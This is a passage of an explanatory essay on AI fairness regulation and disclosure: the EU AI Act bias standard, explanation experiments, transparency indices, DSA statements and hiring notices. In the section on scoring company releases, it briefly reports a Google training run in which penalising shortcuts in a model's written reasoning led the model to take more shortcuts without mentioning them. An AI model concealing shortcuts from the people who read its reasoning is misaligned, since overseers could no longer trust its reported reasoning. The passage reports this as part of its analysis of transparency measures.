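But members of the recipients' council opposed the project and questioned whether the city should use an algorithm to look for suspicious applicants at all, an objection that equal error rates could not resolve. The cancellation also doesn't show that caseworkers are fairer than the model, since their past choices may be biased too. Amsterdam ran a single pilot of one model, which can't establish that fair welfare algorithms are impossible but does show that a well-funded city with good intentions could follow much of the standard advice and still fail to build one.

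### A European standard that lets developers choose

The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach because it has to cover many kinds of systems. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and welfare, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't name a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups. European standards bodies are filling in the details with prEN 18283, a draft standard on managing bias that opened for public comment in October 2026, according to Napolitano.

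The letters "pr" mark a draft. Once the standards bodies adopt a standard and the EU cites it in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, reached that stage on 14 October 2026, but the bias standard has not.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems. The standards were running late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties for uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027.

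The draft of prEN 18283 acknowledges that a system can't optimise every fairness measure at once. Developers must identify the groups at risk, choose a measure for each risk and justify it. Before they run the test, they must also decide how large an error they will tolerate. They record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The developer's choice of measure can decide the result. With a tolerance of five points, the developer of the invented tool that screened groups A and B would report no gap using equal error rates, but a gap of 30 points using predictive parity. The draft doesn't treat either measure as the right one, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's justification.

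Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a developer from measuring a gap of eight points and then announcing that ten is acceptable. It protects less if the developer already knows from informal tests which limits the system will meet. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the same measure and tolerance for all tools of the same kind, as the Justice Department did for Meta's housing ads, though it would need to choose them well.

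The draft also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Napolitano explains that a system counts as acceptable only if tests show that it is. This could matter a great deal with small samples. If the tolerance is five points and a test finds a three-point gap with a margin of error of four, the true gap could be as large as seven. The system would pass if the regulator presumed it fair, but a regulator who wanted proof would ask for more data.

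The draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world effects, perhaps because a developer can't easily observe what every customer does. A hiring tool could therefore pass even if managers ignored half of its recommendations for one group. The required tests don't cover the final hiring decision, which matters most to applicants.

Developers will also assess most of these high-risk systems themselves, with no outside audit before use. Pymetrics tested its own models and reported reassuring results. Its pooled figures were correct, but only outside researchers with access to the records of individual positions found the adverse impact. The European draft would give regulators a written justification to examine, but someone would still have to ask the company for the underlying data and recalculate the results at the right level.

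## Whether required disclosure lets people understand and challenge decisions

A developer's written justification protects people only if someone reads it, finds a weakness in it and has the power to act on it. Disclosure laws depend on an organisation releasing information, someone understanding it, that person being able to act on it, and that action changing the outcome.

People can drop out at every step between disclosure and a corrected decision. Suppose an employer's tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, and the law requires the employer to send each of them a notice about the tool. 900 receive the notice, 300 of those understand it well enough to suspect a mistake, 60 of those complain to someone who can reopen their case, and 20 get an interview. An inspector who counts notices will report 90% compliance, even though only 2% of the applicants got an interview. If the employer rewrote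 the notice so that twice as many people understood it, 40 people would get an interview, assuming the same proportions complained and succeeded. If the employer abolished its complaints procedure, nobody would get an interview, however clear the notice was.

Researchers have mostly studied the steps from disclosure to understanding to challenging a decision one or two at a time. Experiments on explanations test whether people understand a model and make better decisions with it. Studies of disclosure laws usually test only whether organisations disclosed what the law required.

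### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its errors, as many people expect. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The experiments cover the second and third links, understanding and action. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

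The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw a model that used eight. Within each group, some people could see how much each fact added to the price, while the rest saw only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. All the models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in how people used them came from the presentation.

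People who could see inside the two-fact model were the best at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact model followed theirs, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

Seeing inside the model also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, produced much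 the same results.

The last two experiments suggest ways to help people correct a clear model's mistakes. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out an apartment's unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of a clear model essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the clear model's extra detail had overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

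A court could apply this by having judges record their own estimate of a defendant's risk before they see the score. An inspector could check this, which makes it a formal requirement on how people use the tool. The evidence for such a rule is indirect, since the participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to price apartments. They were also using the model rather than being subject to its decisions, so the experiments don't show whether a rejected applicant could use a clear model to contest a result.

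### When explanations help

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Giving them explanations made no significant difference.

One reason may be that explanations persuade people even when the AI is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that participants were more likely to accept an AI recommendation if it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Another reason may be that people don't read the explanations. In an online study in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants spent little time on them.

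Explanations help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled studies. In one, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy at identifying deceptive texts. In the other, explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative.

The paper attributes the poor result to explanations that gave people little information they didn't already have. If a review contains the word "disappointing", for example, highlighting it adds almost nothing, because any reader can see that the writer is unhappy. Few readers know which words are more common in fake reviews, so highlighting those could help. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

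The type of explanation also matters. In a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that explanations based on the importance of each feature did not make participants more accurate. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to reach a different result, did improve accuracy, even though participants found them less understandable. This gives some support to the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case that a company could tell a customer how different data would have changed her score. It also suggests that regulators who test explanations by asking readers whether they were clear may misjudge which ones improve decisions.

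People might also learn to use explanations better if they found out when they had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Lenders get no such feedback about the applicants they refuse.

All of these experiments concern people who make decisions with an AI system's help. They give a regulator good reason to test an explanation on loan officers before requiring lenders to provide it. A borrower, however, has to find a mistake in her own case and persuade someone to correct it. If an explanation makes loan officers more accurate, that is only indirect evidence that it would help her do so.

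### Scoring what companies release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures the first link, release, for companies that make foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which its disclosures meet a written standard. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used in the final training run.

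Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. This high level of agreement suggests that people can specify disclosure precisely enough to measure it reliably. Each company then saw its provisional results and could correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

The average score rose sharply between the first two editions and then fell most of the way back.

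| Edition | Companies scored | Main source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, public documents for 6 | 41 | 95 |

These averages can't be compared directly because the method changed each year. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers made the test harder. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

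Participation also changed. Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers approached in 2025 submitted reports, half as many as the year before. Mistral, a French company that stopped submitting reports, lost 37 points. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company can also earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. One that rents computers may not know how much energy they used, and it can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that would know. This is a sensible way to treat an honest company, but readers still don't get the figure.

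The index contains little about whether people can act on the information companies disclose. The 2025 edition dropped indicators on how companies justify enforcing their usage policies and how users can appeal, and added indicators on how often companies enforce those policies and how the policies differ by region. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, but someone rejected by a hiring tool built on an IBM model couldn't tell from that score why they were rejected or where to complain. Wan and colleagues designed the index to compare companies, so this limits its use but isn't a flaw in its design.

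Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a high score may partly reflect the effort a company put into being scored. Training can weaken a transparency measure more directly. In a small training run at Google, which published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

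### Millions of reasons for removing posts

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform to send users a statement of reasons each time it removes their post or suspends their account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, whether the platform used automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and "clear and user-friendly information" about how to seek redress. Platforms also submit a version without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

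The law therefore addresses both users, who need to understand and challenge individual decisions, and researchers and regulators, who need to compare millions of them. Most audits have examined disclosure for researchers and regulators, mainly by testing whether platforms released consistent information.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. It compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X (formerly Twitter) the least consistent. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, in part because it didn't fully suit what they had to report.

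*Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but continuing problems with compliance, because the database's format left platforms wide discretion. For instance, one platform might record the removal of a threatening post as a response to illegal content, while another might record the same kind of removal as a breach of its own terms. Counts of illegal posts would then differ between the two platforms only because they had chosen different categories.

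A computer can reject an entry with an empty field, but it can't tell whether the stated reason was the real one. An auditor can get closer to the truth by comparing disclosures that should match. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) applies this idea to Instagram's compliance data, drawing on work about consistency in financial auditing. The Commission has also introduced official templates for platforms' transparency reports. The two large audits used data from the first few months, so their findings may not reflect the current quality of entries.

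Researchers could find these inconsistencies only because the law had made platforms publish entries in a common format, so the finding is partly encouraging for disclosure even though it reflects poorly on the platforms. Baumeister and colleagues later used the same database to compare how often Google Play used automated moderation in different languages.

The database is much less useful to someone whose post has disappeared. Its entries contain no personal data, so she can't easily find her own case and depends on the statement the platform sent her. She can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. The database records the original restrictions but not the results of any appeals, so a researcher can't use it alone to find out whether clearer statements led to more successful challenges.

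### A notice before the decision

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use hiring software to publish bias audits. According to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), they must also tell job seekers that a tool screens them and which "qualifications or characteristics" it uses. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking the claims that AI agents make, notes that employers must give this notice ten business days in advance.

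It is hard to confirm even that employers released these notices. Wright and colleagues found notices from only 13 of their 391 employers but, as with the audits, the law may not have applied to all the others. The city also lets employers put the notice in a job advertisement or send it by post or email, so a search of company websites would miss some. The study therefore doesn't give a compliance rate, and it doesn't show how many applicants read or understood a notice.

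The notice is of limited use to an applicant because it comes ten business days before the employer uses the tool, when there is no score or reason for rejection to disclose. Suppose the notice explains that a tool assesses "communication skills" from a recorded interview. An applicant who later gets a low score because the software misheard her accent could not learn this from the notice. *Pramana* argues that an applicant or auditor who wants to contest a decision needs evidence about that candidate, including what the system claimed and which source it relied on.

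Advance notice could still help if applicants could choose to be assessed another way. The law says the notice must let candidates request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide an alternative process. An applicant who objects to the software may have to choose between accepting it and giving up on the job. If she thinks the employer has broken the law, she can complain to the city, although most of the state comptroller's test calls never reached the responsible department.

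The EU's AI Act comes closer to what she needs. According to *Record Sufficiency*, Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation comes after the decision, when there is a particular result to dispute.

### Journalists, researchers and courts

Supporters reply that disclosure can help people who don't use it themselves. If one reporter understands what an employer has published, and the employer then corrects its tool, all 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants in the earlier example might benefit, including the 700 who never received or understood the notice. Wan and colleagues likewise expect their index to help policymakers, journalists, investors and business customers put pressure on companies.

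The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required lenders to publish figures on where they made home loans. In May 1988, the reporter Bill Dedman used lenders' reports to the federal government for "The Color of Money", a series in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. He found that Atlanta's banks and savings institutions made about five times as many loans in white neighbourhoods as in Black neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

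Within weeks, the city's largest banks committed $77 million to low-interest loans, mainly for the neglected neighbourhoods. The next year, Congress expanded the law to require data on each applicant's race, sex and income. The Justice Department investigated Atlanta lenders, and in 1992 one of them, Decatur Federal, agreed to pay $1 million to 48 Black people whose applications it had rejected.

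All four links held in this case, but most borrowers took no part in the second and third. Lenders had been releasing figures for more than a decade before the series appeared, which suggests that publication alone was not enough. The figures also couldn't show how much of the gap was due to discrimination, because they left out applicants' debts and credit histories. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston later collected such data for their own area and found that these factors explained much, but not all, of the racial gap in rejections.

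Outsiders can sometimes get a correction without any required disclosure, if they can test the product themselves. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. All three products had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies' products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

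This comparison suggests that public criticism mattered, although the companies may have differed in other ways. The retest measured how well one component, the software, classified faces, but not whether the companies' customers treated anyone better as a result.

Courts can compel an organisation to release information it wants to keep secret. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell sharply, state officials refused to explain the formula and called it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of about 4,000 people, and a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. Experts then found that the state had built it on badly flawed data. In 2016 the court ruled that the budget system was unreliable enough to violate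 the constitutional right to due process, and ordered the state to fix it.

Almost none of the people affected could have analysed the formula themselves, but their lawyers could hire experts to do it. They also knew their budgets had fallen, so they had a reason to look for help. A rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software screened her has no reason to contact a lawyer or a reporter.
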